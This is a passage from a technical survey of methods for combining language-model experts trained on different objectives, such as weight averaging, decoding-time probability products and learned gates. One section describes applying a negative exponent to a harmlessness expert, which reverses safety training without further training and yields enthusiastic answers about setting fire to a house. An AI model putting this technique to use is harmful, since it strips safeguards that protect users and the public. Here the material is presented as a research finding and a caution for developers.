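Expert 1 is at (0,0) and expert 2 is at (1,1). Each scores 0 on its own reward and −5 on the other's. At equal weights, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Parameters | Score on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | (0,0) or (1,1) | −2.5 |
| Average of the experts | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 |
| Weighted-sum optimum | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.80 |

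The average halves the loss from random choice but doesn't reach the optimum. $J_1$ is four times as sensitive to $y$ as to $x$, and $J_2$ is four times as sensitive to $x$ as to $y$, so the best compromise sets $x$ close to expert 2's value and $y$ close to expert 1's. An average moves both parameters by the same fraction, so it can't leave the line $x=y$.

The numbers in front of the squares are the rewards' curvatures, which measure how quickly the score falls as a parameter moves away from its best value. If both rewards had curvatures of 1 and 4 in the same order, the best compromise would be (0.5, 0.5), and averaging the weights would give exactly that point. The loss from averaging grows as the two rewards' curvatures diverge. The next table replaces the 4 in both formulas with a ratio $m$.

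| Ratio $m$ | Random choice | Average | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.67 |
| 4 | −2.5 | −1.25 | −0.80 |
| 10 | −5.5 | −2.75 | −0.91 |

The average beats random choice in every row, as it always does when the rewards are quadratic and curve downwards. In the last row, however, its loss is three times that of the optimum. Passing the linear mode connectivity test is therefore weak evidence that a model is near the front. Rame and colleagues prove an upper bound on the shortfall for two quadratic rewards of this kind. At $m=4$ the bound equals the actual shortfall of 0.45, so this example is a worst case for its curvature ratio. A quadratic approximates a real reward well only while the experts stay close together.

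The best coefficient can also differ from $w$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which expert $i$ beats the other expert on reward $i$, and let $w_2$ be the user's weight on the second reward. In the quadratic case, the best coefficient for expert 2 is

$$\lambda_2=\frac{w_2\,\Delta_2}{w_1\,\Delta_1+w_2\,\Delta_2}$$

In the example, $\Delta_1=\Delta_2=5$, so $\lambda_2=w_2$. Multiplying $J_2$ by 4, as might happen if a new reward model used a wider scale, leaves expert 2's best parameters at (1,1) but raises $\Delta_2$ to 20 and the best coefficient at equal weights to 0.8. A coefficient of 0.5 then gives a weighted sum of −3.125, compared with −2.0 for 0.8. Weighted-sum training would adjust to the new scale automatically, but averaging with $\lambda=w$ doesn't. Developers should therefore put the rewards on comparable scales or choose the coefficients on validation prompts. In an image-captioning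 test, Rame and colleagues found that setting $\lambda=w$ and choosing $\lambda$ by validation both came close to the best result.

No single coefficient can reach (0.8, 0.2). That would require separate coefficients for $x$ and $y$, which is the idea behind methods that learn a coefficient for each layer.

### Combining preferences about style

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, used weight averaging to match individual users' preferences. They trained six experts from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, one for each side of three opposed pairs: wording for a primary-school pupil or a PhD student, concise or detailed answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. Each simulated user picked one side of every pair, which gives eight combinations, and the researchers averaged the weights of the three matching experts. They never averaged two opposite experts,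 so they did not test the method on directly contradictory preferences.

The main baseline was a single policy trained on all eight preference combinations, with the preferences written into the prompt. GPT-4 compared the two methods on 50 test prompts per combination and preferred the averaged experts in 53% of the decided cases. Human judges, drawn from a pool of 24 crowdworkers, preferred the single policy in 56%. The human judgments deserve more weight because GPT-4 also supplied the preference labels for training. Both results are uncertain because Jang and colleagues used the same 50 prompts to choose which training checkpoints to keep.

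The modular design helped more when two new tones, sassy and sarcastic, doubled the number of combinations to 16. The single policy had to be retrained on all 16, while the averaging method needed only two new experts. The averaged models then won 59% of the decided comparisons judged by GPT-4.

With $d$ pairs of opposed preferences, there are $2^d$ ways to choose one preference from each pair, but only $2d$ experts to train. Jang and colleagues therefore describe the amount of training as growing linearly instead of exponentially. The exponential figure assumes that a single policy must be trained on every combination, but a conditioned model such as MAESTRO can be trained on a sample of preferences instead.

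### Training the experts on mixed rewards

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, keep the averaging step but change what the experts train on. Each expert maximises a mixture that gives a share $\beta$ to its main reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With two objectives, the training rewards are

$$h_1=\beta r_1+(1-\beta)r_2,\qquad h_2=(1-\beta)r_1+\beta r_2$$

where $\beta$ lies between 0.5 and 1. At $\beta=1$ this is rewarded soups. The developer then chooses the coefficients so that the experts' reward mixtures, combined with those coefficients, add up to the user's preference. If the columns of a matrix $B$ hold the mixtures, this means solving $B\lambda=w$. For two objectives the solution is

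$$\lambda_1=\frac{w_1-(1-\beta)}{2\beta-1},\qquad \lambda_2=1-\lambda_1$$

With $\beta=0.6$, a user who wants weights of (0.6, 0.4) gets expert 1 unchanged, and a user who wants equal weights gets the equal average of the two experts. For weights of (1, 0), the coefficients are 3 and −2, so the method extrapolates past expert 1, away from expert 2.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two quadratic rewards:

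$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The single-reward experts are at (1,1) and (3,−1), and their equal average is (2,0). The optimum for equal weights is (2,−0.6). Experts trained with $\beta=0.6$ are much closer together, at about (1.8,−0.45) and (2.2,−0.71), and their average of (2,−0.58) is almost exactly at the optimum. The weighted reward is −3.5 for the average of the single-reward experts, and −2.6 for both the average of the $\beta=0.6$ experts and the optimum.

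Much of that gain is possible without new experts, though. The second reward has the larger $\Delta$ (20 against 8), so the formula for the best coefficient gives 0.71 for the second single-reward expert. Using this coefficient instead of a plain average raises the score from −3.5 to −2.86, which closes about 70% of the gap without further training.

In the example, mixed-reward experts do worse than ordinary experts at the ends of the front. For a user who cares only about $r_1$, the coefficients 3 and −2 give the point (1, 0.06), which scores −0.87, while the ordinary expert scores 0. Mixed-reward experts are accurate near the preferences they trained on, but errors grow as they extrapolate further. The problem gets worse as $\beta$ approaches 0.5, because the denominator $2\beta-1$ approaches 0. A $\beta$ near 1 avoids this but leaves the experts almost as far apart as in rewarded soups.

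Xie and colleagues found that their extrapolated models often beat the single-reward experts even on those experts' own rewards. They attribute this to steadier training. When they trained for factuality alone, the policy moved away from its starting model so quickly that they had to stop early, but with the mixed reward they could keep training. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better-trained experts rather than from the geometry of weight space.

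To choose $\beta$, they train candidates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual steps and keep the one with the largest hypervolume. On question answering with T5-large, a much smaller model than LLaMA-7B, the short runs selected 0.6 for all three pairs of objectives. Full training gave these hypervolumes:

| Objectives | Rewarded soups | $\beta=0.6$ | $\beta=0.7$ | $\beta=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
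| Factuality and relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Factuality and completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Each value of $\beta$ is best in one row, so the short runs picked the best value for only one pair. The accompanying discussion also lists 0.6 as best in the last row, but the numbers contradict this. Every value still beats rewarded soups, as did eight other reward mixtures that Xie and colleagues constructed at random, so the exact skew seems to matter less than having some skew. Solving for the coefficients matters more. When they kept the mixed-reward experts but set $\lambda=w$, the results fell below rewarded soups on factuality and completeness. With $\beta=0.6$, setting $\lambda=w$ maps the full range of user preferences to between 40% and 60%.

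*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same technique to generate dangerous traffic situations for testing self-driving cars. One expert is trained mostly to generate scenarios that cause crashes and the other mostly to generate realistic driving, but each is also rewarded in part for the other goal. Interpolating between the two experts controls how aggressive the simulated traffic is.

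### Two code models in place of a series of runs

Both original soup papers used 7-billion-parameter models and short responses. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, provide evidence from larger reasoning models trained to solve programming-contest problems, where a program must give the right output within limits on time and memory. They trained separate policies from one 32-billion-parameter model and varied only how strict the tests were. The loosest reward required a program to pass only the tests with small inputs, so a slow brute-force solution could succeed, while the strictest required it to pass every test.

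All the policies solved a similar share of held-out hard problems, but loosely trained policies wrote more programs that exceeded the limits, while strictly trained ones wrote more programs with wrong answers. Training at six levels of strictness produced a frontier between these two kinds of failure. Zheng and colleagues recovered the same frontier by interpolating between just two checkpoints, one loosely trained and one strictly trained.

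Extrapolating beyond the two models continued this trend. Let $\alpha$ be the coefficient on the strict model and $1-\alpha$ the coefficient on the loose one. Between $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\alpha=1.5$, the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat while the mix of failures kept shifting. Further out, the models increasingly ran out of tokens before producing a usable program. At $\alpha=2$, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27) on the problems both solved.

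The pattern held whether models reasoned without tools, ran Python while reasoning, or had a full terminal. It also appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model, though with a narrower safe range for extrapolation. Many programs that hit a limit might also have contained bugs, so Zheng and colleagues gave them 100 times as long to run and examined those that still failed. They reclassified between 5% and 32% of these failures, and the frontier was still present afterwards.

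This case is favourable for averaging because the two endpoint models were trained on the same problems with the same pass-or-fail reward, and only the set of tests differed. The trade-off is also between two kinds of failure, rather than two rewards that the policies were trained to maximise. The result supports interpolation at modern scale between models that differ in one controlled way, but it doesn't show how well averaging would combine a helpfulness expert with a harmlessness expert.

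### What the experts must share

Averaging requires identical architectures, since every parameter in one model needs a counterpart in the other. It also requires a common starting model because, as Song and Zheng explain, the hidden units in a layer can be reordered, together with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained from different random starts may detect the same feature in unit 5 of one and unit 800 of the other, and averaging them position by position mixes unrelated features. Fine-tuning from a common model largely preserves each unit's role.

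Adapters need some extra care. An adapter stores its change to a weight matrix as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Averaging the products of two adapters gives $\tfrac12(B_1A_1+B_2A_2)$. Averaging the factors separately and then multiplying gives

$$\tfrac14\,(B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1)$$

The last two terms combine half of one expert with half of the other, and neither expert learned them. Only the first calculation is equivalent to averaging the full models.

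Given a common start, the main concern is distance. Song and Zheng give a bound for an equal average of two models. If no direction in parameter space has a curvature above $L$, then

$$\text{loss}(\text{average})-\text{average loss}\;\le\;\frac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

The left side is how much worse weight averaging can do than random choice. Doubling the distance between the experts quadruples this possible shortfall.

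Longer training usually increases the distance. Rame and colleagues doubled the number of steps on news summaries and still got good fronts. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained adapters for five domains, each for up to five times the number of steps that gave its lowest validation loss. Simple averaging worked best with experts that had stopped before that point, and by the end of training its accuracy had fallen by 14 to 23 percentage points. The loss still rose only moderately along the line between experts, and Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that the experts had picked up peculiarities of their training data rather than moved into separate regions. A plain average passes on these peculiarities, but methods that discard small or conflicting changes can partly remove them.

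Averaging works better when the experts start from a base model with more pre-training. *Diffract* (2026) continued the pre-training of several base models on separate domains, such as mathematics and general text, and then interpolated between the resulting experts' weights. When the base model had seen 20 billion tokens, the interpolated models performed below the straight line between the experts. At 400 billion tokens they were roughly on the line, and at 4 trillion they were above it, most clearly for the larger model. Training directly on a mixture of the domains gave better results at every scale.

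The direction of the experts' weight changes is a less reliable warning sign. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on identical mathematics solutions with different algorithms and random seeds. Two runs of the same algorithm with different seeds could change the weights in almost unrelated directions, yet a model halfway between them performed about as well as either. The paper also reports a sharp barrier between a DPO model and one trained with another method. But the quoted losses along the path rise from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64, and 8.64 is the loss of the DPO model itself, so no quoted point is worse than that endpoint. This loss measure also penalises DPO for writing longer solutions before the answer.

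Conflict between the rewards is harder to avoid, because it is the reason for wanting a trade-off. Rame and colleagues found that averaging did best relative to weighted-sum training when the rewards were similar. In image captioning, it did worse than weighted-sum training when they paired two dissimilar quality scores, and in image generation its results deteriorated when they added a reward that conflicted with image quality. They expect experts for fully opposed rewards to drift further apart. In the captioning task, including a third policy trained at equal weights in the average improved the front. A developer who finds the middle of an averaged front too low can therefore train one more policy there and interpolate between it and each expert.

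## Mixing experts while the model generates

Developers can also leave the experts' weights unchanged and combine their next-token probabilities. All the experts stay loaded, and the preference vector takes effect during generation. This approach has a stronger theoretical basis than averaging weights because, under certain assumptions, the best policy for every preference vector can be derived from the single-objective experts.

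### Why the experts can supply the whole front

Take one prompt, and suppose that each expert maximises its own reward $r_i$ minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ that holds it near a shared starting model $\pi_0$. For each objective, define the policy

$$\pi_i(y)=\frac{1}{Z_i}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r_i(y)/\beta}$$

where $y$ is a response and $Z_i$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the training objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

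$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z_i-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical. The best policy for objective $i$ is therefore $\pi_i$. By the same argument, the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{\,w\cdot r/\beta}$.

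Now raise each expert's probability to the power $w_i$ and multiply the results:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\sum_i w_i}\,e^{\,\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta}\;=\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,w\cdot r(y)/\beta}$$

The last step holds because the weights sum to 1. The product of the experts is the optimal policy for weighted-sum training, so $M$ training runs are enough for every preference vector. The calculation needs no reward model and handles reward scales correctly, because quadrupling $r_2$ quadruples its effect on expert 2's log-probabilities, just as it would in weighted-sum training.

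The product behaves differently from a random choice between experts. The invented figures below illustrate this for the question about hunting for fun, with the two objectives weighted equally.

| Response | Helpfulness expert | Harmlessness expert | Random choice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of animals | 70% | 2% | 36% | 23% |
| List with advice on licences | 28% | 28% | 28% | 54% |
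| Refusal | 2% | 70% | 36% | 23% |

Neither expert produces the careful answer very often, but it is the most probable response under the product because both experts assign it a reasonable probability. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, call the product consensus-seeking. A response that any expert rules out gets zero probability, so a safety expert can block a response whatever the other experts assign it. Averaging the probabilities instead keeps every response that at least one expert would give.

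The derivation comes from *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which also proves that weight averaging has no comparable guarantee. The best policy for $w$ may not lie anywhere between the experts' weights. One exception is when the experts differ only in a linear final layer, since averaging that layer's weights also averages the scores it produces for each token.

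### Why the KL penalty matters

The penalty usually serves to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Here it also preserves information about compromises, as an example from Shi and colleagues shows. Suppose there are four responses. Response 1 scores 1 on the first objective and −1 on the second, and response 2 scores the reverse. The third scores 0.5 on both objectives, and the last scores 0 on both.

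Without a penalty, expert 1 always gives response 1 and expert 2 always gives response 2. At equal weights, the best policy would always give the response that scores 0.5, which could be response 3 or response 4. The experts behave the same in either case, so no method of combining them can identify which response it is.

With a penalty, each expert keeps some probability on every response, and the rewards can be inferred from these probabilities. If the starting model treats all four responses equally and $\beta=0.2$, expert 1 gives the good compromise about 8% of the probability it gives response 1. At $\beta=0.001$, the value Bai and colleagues used, the ratio on this reward scale would be $e^{-500}$. The compromise would then practically never appear in training, so training would not make the expert's probability for it accurate. A stronger penalty therefore makes experts easier to combine,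 but it limits how far each can improve on its own reward.

### Multi-Objective Decoding

Sampling from the product would require its normalising constant, which is a sum over every possible response. Shi and colleagues avoid computing this sum by searching for the response with the highest product. They prove that, among all responses whose weighted reward reaches a certain threshold, this response has the highest probability under the starting model.

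Their method, Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD), carries out the search one token at a time. At each step, every expert reads the prompt and the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token $s$. MOD then appends the token

$$\arg\max_{s}\;\prod_i \pi_i(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. This is equivalent to averaging the experts' token scores with weights $w$. MOD can also use beam search, which keeps several partial responses and ranks them by the product for the whole text so far.

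This method produces one response per prompt rather than a policy to sample from, so Shi and colleagues could not measure how far the combined system had moved from its starting model. They published example responses instead.

### The gap between tokens and whole responses

Multiplying next-token probabilities is different from multiplying the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose two equally weighted experts generate two-token responses. Both give A and B a 50% chance each as the first token. After A, one expert gives C 90% and D 10%, and the other gives the reverse. After B, both give C and D 50% each.

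| Response | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Square root of product | Exact mixture | Token-level mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 18.75% | 25% |
| A D | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 18.75% | 25% |
| B C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 31.25% | 25% |
| B D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 31.25% | 25% |

The exact mixture starts with A 37.5% of the time. Token-level mixing starts with A 50% of the time, because the two experts have the same probabilities for the first token and that step doesn't account for how they differ later. Each response that starts with A has a high reward on one objective and a low reward on the other, while responses that start with B have acceptable rewards on both.

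The exact rule multiplies each token's score by a term for everything that could follow:

$$\pi_w(s \mid y_{<t})\;\propto\;\Big[\prod_i \pi_i(s \mid y_{<t})^{w_i}\Big]\,O(y_{<t},s)$$

$O$ is the overlap, the sum over all continuations of the experts' weighted product. It equals 1 if the experts have identical probabilities for everything that follows and is lower otherwise. In the example, the overlap is 1 after B but $0.3+0.3=0.6$ after A. The error can grow quickly with length. If five later tokens on the A branch each had an overlap of 0.6, the exact mixture would start with A only 7% of the time, while token-level mixing would still give 50%.

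Beam search partly corrects this. With two beams, it would keep both A and B, score all four full responses and return one that starts with B. It helps only if the difference between the openings appears before the better one drops out of the beam, which is unlikely when an opening's effects appear a paragraph later. Shi and colleagues list the step from whole responses to individual tokens among their method's limitations.

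Chan and colleagues demonstrate the effect with the small model GPT-2 and two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions and scored each with both the whole-response product and the token-level product. The token-level product gave too much probability to generic text such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan.", which suits both prompts. They then scored the same completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-response product and 0.090 with the token-level product. The test used two prompts for an old model rather than two trained experts, so the size of the gap may differ for trained experts.

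Chan and colleagues then use sequential Monte Carlo to get closer to the exact mixture. The algorithm extends many partial responses in parallel and weights each one to correct for the difference between the distribution it was sampled from and the target distribution. In the two-token example, half the partial responses would start with A. After the second token, those that start with A would each have a weight of 0.6 and those that start with B a weight of 1, which brings A's share down to the correct 37.5%. When the weights become too uneven, the algorithm copies the heavier partial responses and drops the lighter ones.

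The result approaches the exact mixture as the number of partial responses grows, and Chan and colleagues found that a closer approximation can improve results on text-generation tasks. But every model has to evaluate every partial response, so 20 partial responses and three experts require 60 evaluations for each new token.

### Other assumptions

The derivation assumes that each expert has reached the optimum for its penalised reward. Shi and colleagues prove that the loss from imperfect experts grows at most in proportion to the largest error in any expert's log-probability for a response. This bound is weaker for long responses because errors can add up over tokens. A log-probability error of 0.01 per token can reach 2 over a 200-token response, which makes the response's probability wrong by a factor of about seven.

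The experts also need the same starting model and the same penalty strength. If the strengths differ, the product optimises $\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta_i$. With strengths of 0.1 and 0.2, a user who asks for equal weights gets the trade-off for weights of 67% on the first objective and 33% on the second. A developer who knows the strengths can correct the exponents, but the strengths used for published models are often unknown.

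MOD requires the experts to share a vocabulary because it multiplies their probabilities for the same token. Chan and colleagues remove this requirement by converting each model's token probabilities into probabilities over bytes.

Unlike weight averaging, MOD doesn't need identical architectures. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter model trained for code with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained on human preferences about helpfulness and safety, and the other on feedback about answer quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the code model alone, and its rate of toxic output was 0.6%, compared with the code model's 5%. But at roughly equal weights, the coding score fell to 22.0, below all three models on their own. These models don't share a starting model, so the theory doesn't explain either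 result, and a developer would have to test each set of weights.

### Negative weights

The exponents can also be negative, as long as they sum to 1. A negative exponent on the harmlessness expert favors text that the expert was trained to avoid. When Shi and colleagues changed the exponents for helpfulness and harmlessness from (1, 0) to (5, −4), the average harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9. The combined experts answered a question about setting fire to a house in fluent, enthusiastic prose. Averaging the experts' parameters with the same coefficients produced a model that only repeated the word "Start".

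If a developer releases a safety expert and another expert trained from the same starting model, an attacker can use them to reverse the safety training without any further training or harmful data.

### The cost of running every expert

MOD needs a forward pass through all $M$ experts for every token. In *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) measured its inference load with three objectives at 3.1 times that of a weight-averaged model. Memory is less of a problem if the experts are adapters on a shared base. Kong and colleagues put the memory needed at about 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter base plus 0.19 GB per adapter, so three experts fit in less than 15 GB, compared with 42 GB for three full models.

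Shi and colleagues derive a variant for large models that reduces compute by training only small experts. During generation, it multiplies the large model's next-token probabilities by a weighted product of the small experts' probabilities, then divides by those of the small starting model. This applies the effect of the small models' training to the large model.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, object to how much computation MOD needs and to its dependence on the experts' fixed abilities. They first use their earlier Bone Soups method to merge the experts into one model that fits the user's preference. They then merge several value models, which estimate how well a partial response will turn out, into a single guide that adjusts the merged model's token scores. The number of models running at each token therefore doesn't grow with the number of objectives. They merge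 the experts first because they found that some base models are easier to guide than others.

### When the coefficients should differ from the preference

According to the derivation, the exponents equal $w$ for every prompt and token. Real experts fall short of their optimum, though, and some methods combine the experts' internal computations instead of their output probabilities. In either case, other coefficients may work better, and the best ones may depend on the prompt. For example, the harmlessness expert has much more to contribute when the question is about breaking into a house than when it is about holiday destinations.

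Kong and colleagues tested how much this matters when merging experts' weights. For each prompt, they generated responses with many different coefficients and recorded the rewards. For a user with preference $w$, they then compared setting the coefficients to $w$ with picking the best coefficients for each prompt after seeing the rewards.

| Task | Preference with the largest gap | Coefficients equal to $w$ | Best per prompt | Gain |
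|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.590 | 0.668 | 13.1% |
| Assistant | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.553 | 0.660 | 19.3% |
| Summarisation | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.600 | 0.749 | 24.7% |

They summarise this as leaving up to 24.7% of attainable utility unused, but that percentage is relative to the lower score. As a share of the attainable score, the loss is up to 19.8%.

Even this figure overstates what a practical method could gain. Picking the best of many responses raises the score even when the coefficients have no systematic effect, and a deployed system has to choose its coefficients before any reward is available. At one end of the front, with all the weight on the third summarisation reward, choosing coefficients for each prompt still gained 19%, although one expert had trained for that reward. Some of the gap must therefore come from imperfect experts or from selection among many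 outputs.

Coefficients can also change within a response. Instead of using a fixed $w$, *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates, for each block of text, the weights under which the current result would score worst. This steers generation towards whichever objective is being neglected. The calculation adds less than 4.5% to the latency of comparable methods. With up to ten objectives, the method scored higher on the worst-performing objective than equal weights did, although both methods did worse as objectives were added.

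### Gates inside the network

A gate is a small network that reads the model's internal state and sets the experts' coefficients. If $h$ is the input to a layer, $W$ the layer's frozen weights and $\Delta_i$ the change that expert $i$'s adapter makes to them, the gated layer computes

$$Wh+\sum_i \lambda_i(h)\,\Delta_i h$$

If the coefficients were constant, this would equal $(W+\sum_i\lambda_i\Delta_i)h$, which is ordinary weight averaging, so any advantage of a gate comes from letting the coefficients vary with the prompt, token and layer.

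A gate needs much less computation than MOD because the base weights run only once per token. Li and colleagues found that their gated method with three objectives used 1.23 times as much computation at inference as an averaged model. Kong and colleagues list computation as proportional to the number of experts for both that method and their own, but the formula above repeats computation only for the adapters, each of which has less than 2% of the base model's parameters.

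### Hierarchical Experts

Li and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Experts (HoE), compresses each existing single-objective model into an adapter. For a mathematics model, they subtracted the starting model's weights from its weights, discarded the smallest 40% of the changes, kept the 128 largest components of what remained and multiplied the result by 1.9. The adapter raised the starting model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 26% to 68%, close to the full mathematics model's 71%.

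HoE next merges the single-objective models at intermediate preferences, such as (0.5, 0.5), and compresses the results into more adapters. Neither step requires training. It then adds *routers*, gates with a single linear layer at each point where the adapters act. Each router serves one preference vector and is trained by reinforcement learning on a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff objective, while all the adapters stay frozen. When trained on an ordinary weighted sum instead, the routers tended to drift towards the ends of the front and sometimes became unstable.

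For a new preference vector, HoE finds the nearest adapters and routers and weights them so that their preference vectors average to the requested one. For example, with a preference of (0.6, 0.4), those at (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) get weights of 80% and 20%. A typical system for two objectives has three adapters and one router.

Li and colleagues tested the parts separately, starting with the two single-objective adapters. Adding one router improved results modestly around its preference vector. Adding a merged adapter instead improved them more, but performance dropped at other preferences. The router and merged adapter together covered nearly the whole front, and two merged adapters without a router came close to separately trained policies. Most of the improvement came from the extra adapters, while the router covered the preferences between them.

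The paper's abstract describes HoE as eliminating the need for model training, which is true only of the adapters. When Kong and colleagues reproduced the method on three tasks, training the routers took 140 GPU hours, nearly as many as the 152 for training the experts. HoE also needs suitable single-objective models, and Li and colleagues caution that the merging and compression may fail for some objectives.

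### Evolutionary Soups

Kong and colleagues use one gate for all layers. It is a two-layer network with about a million parameters that takes the hidden state after each layer's attention step as input. Because the hidden state changes from layer to layer, the same gate produces different coefficients at each one. Its output function can set a coefficient to exactly 0 or 1, so the gate can switch an expert off or use it alone.

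Instead of training each gate for a chosen preference, Evolutionary Soups develops a population of gates that should cover the front together. The population has 20 gates for two objectives and 40 for three, all starting from random weights. Each generation then proceeds as follows:

1. Pairs of gates produce new ones. Each weight comes from one parent or the other at random, and random noise changes some of the weights.
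2. The algorithm draws 1,024 fresh prompts, generates responses with every old and new gate, and averages the rewards for each objective.
3. It discards every gate that another gate dominates.
4. It fills the next population one place at a time, always adding the gate that contributes the most extra hypervolume to those already chosen.

As an example of the last step, suppose four gates score (1,3), (2,2), (3,1) and (2.5,1.5), with three places available and a reference point of (0,0). The gate at (2,2) is chosen first because it covers the largest area, 4. The gate at (2.5,1.5) covers the next largest, 3.75, but would add only 0.75 because the rest overlaps with the first. The gates at (1,3) and (3,1) add 1 each, so they fill the remaining places. Ranking the gates by their separate areas would have kept both (2,2) and (2.5,1.5), which are near-duplicates.

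Kong and colleagues state that this greedy selection is exact for up to three objectives and never lowers the population's hypervolume on a given set of prompts. A small example contradicts both claims. Suppose the current population has two gates, at (1,3.5) and (3.5,1), which together cover an area of 6. If a new gate appears at (2,2), greedy selection takes it first because it covers an area of 4, while each of the others covers 3.5. It then adds one of the others, for a total of 5.5. Greedy selection is still guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible hypervolume.

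Drawing fresh prompts each time makes a weak gate unlikely to survive many generations by luck. Kong and colleagues also tried keeping only gates that did well both on the current prompts and on average over previous generations. The final front was worse, because new gates had no earlier results and rarely survived long enough to be tested properly.

The system uses the preference vector $w$ only after the search. When a user supplies $w$, the system compares the gates' stored rewards and picks the gate with the highest weighted sum or the smallest Tchebycheff distance from the ideal point. Two users with similar preferences may therefore get the same gate. Weighted sums never select gates on non-convex parts of the front, so those gates are useful only with the Tchebycheff rule.

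One example prompt asks how to hack a computer network. With all the weight on helpfulness, the reply from the selected gate begins to explain how an attack works. At equal weights, the model refuses, explains that hacking is illegal and suggests resources for learning about network security. With all the weight on safety, it gives a one-line refusal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the one-line refusal scores only 0.05 higher on safety than the equal-weights reply but 0.35 lower on helpfulness.

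### Which parts of the method matter

Kong and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time on BeaverTails and measured the hypervolume with two base models.

| Variant | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.807 | 0.888 |
| Selection by spacing between gates | 0.786 | 0.879 |
| One set of coefficients for all layers | 0.654 | 0.871 |
| Gate trained by gradient descent | 0.603 | 0.846 |

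Separate coefficients for each layer look essential with LLaMA, but with Qwen they raise the hypervolume by only 2% and hardly change the average weighted-sum utility (0.806 against 0.804). Kong and colleagues conclude that the results hold for both models. That is true of the ranking, but a developer couldn't predict from these figures how much a per-layer gate would help a third model.

The last row isn't a clean test of evolution against gradient descent, because its results come from HoE, which has different gates and additional merged adapters. Kong and colleagues also tried improving the evolved gates by gradient descent, which made some better and others worse. In the weighted-sum version of that test, each gate trained for the preference vector that gave it the highest score. That vector always puts all the weight on the gate's strongest objective, so training would push balanced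 gates towards one end of the front.

### The cost of evaluating a population

The gates are tiny, but evaluating them requires generating text with the full model. If each generation of the search produces one new gate for each existing one, 30 generations on BeaverTails require about 1.2 million responses. On the assistant task, with 40 gates and 105 generations, the total is 8.6 million. Kong and colleagues identify evaluation as the main bottleneck. The search took 350 GPU hours across their three tasks, more than twice as many as training the experts.

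Training a separate policy for each of the 11 or 21 preference vectors tested took 929 GPU hours, so the search takes less compute for a product that needs many trade-offs. On BeaverTails, the experts and the search together took 55 hours, about the same as training five separate policies. On the other two tasks, they took about as long as training 11 policies. More objectives would probably require a larger population of gates, because a fixed number would cover a larger front more thinly.

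### What frozen experts cannot supply

A gate can only combine changes that the experts have already learned. In the earlier two-parameter model, with experts at (0,0) and (1,1), a per-layer gate could reach the best compromise at (0.8,0.2) if the two parameters were in different layers. But if a third parameter were 0 in both experts and had to be 1 in the compromise, no choice of coefficients could produce it, because every weighted average of 0 and 0 is 0.

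The same can happen with behaviour. If a helpfulness expert has learned to answer everything and a harmlessness expert to refuse anything doubtful, neither may have learned to write a careful partial answer. The base model may still be able to write one, but neither expert's training has strengthened that ability. Kong and colleagues give this limit as the reason their method still falls short of separately trained policies on the assistant task. They also note that the safety of the experts limits what any gate can achieve.

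HoE's merged adapters don't remove the limit, because they come from the same single-objective models. A developer can raise it by training the experts on mixed rewards before combining them, as Xie and colleagues do in Bone Soups. Kong and colleagues suggest training the experts and the gate together, but developers would then no longer be able to reuse existing experts unchanged.

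## Distilling domain experts into one model

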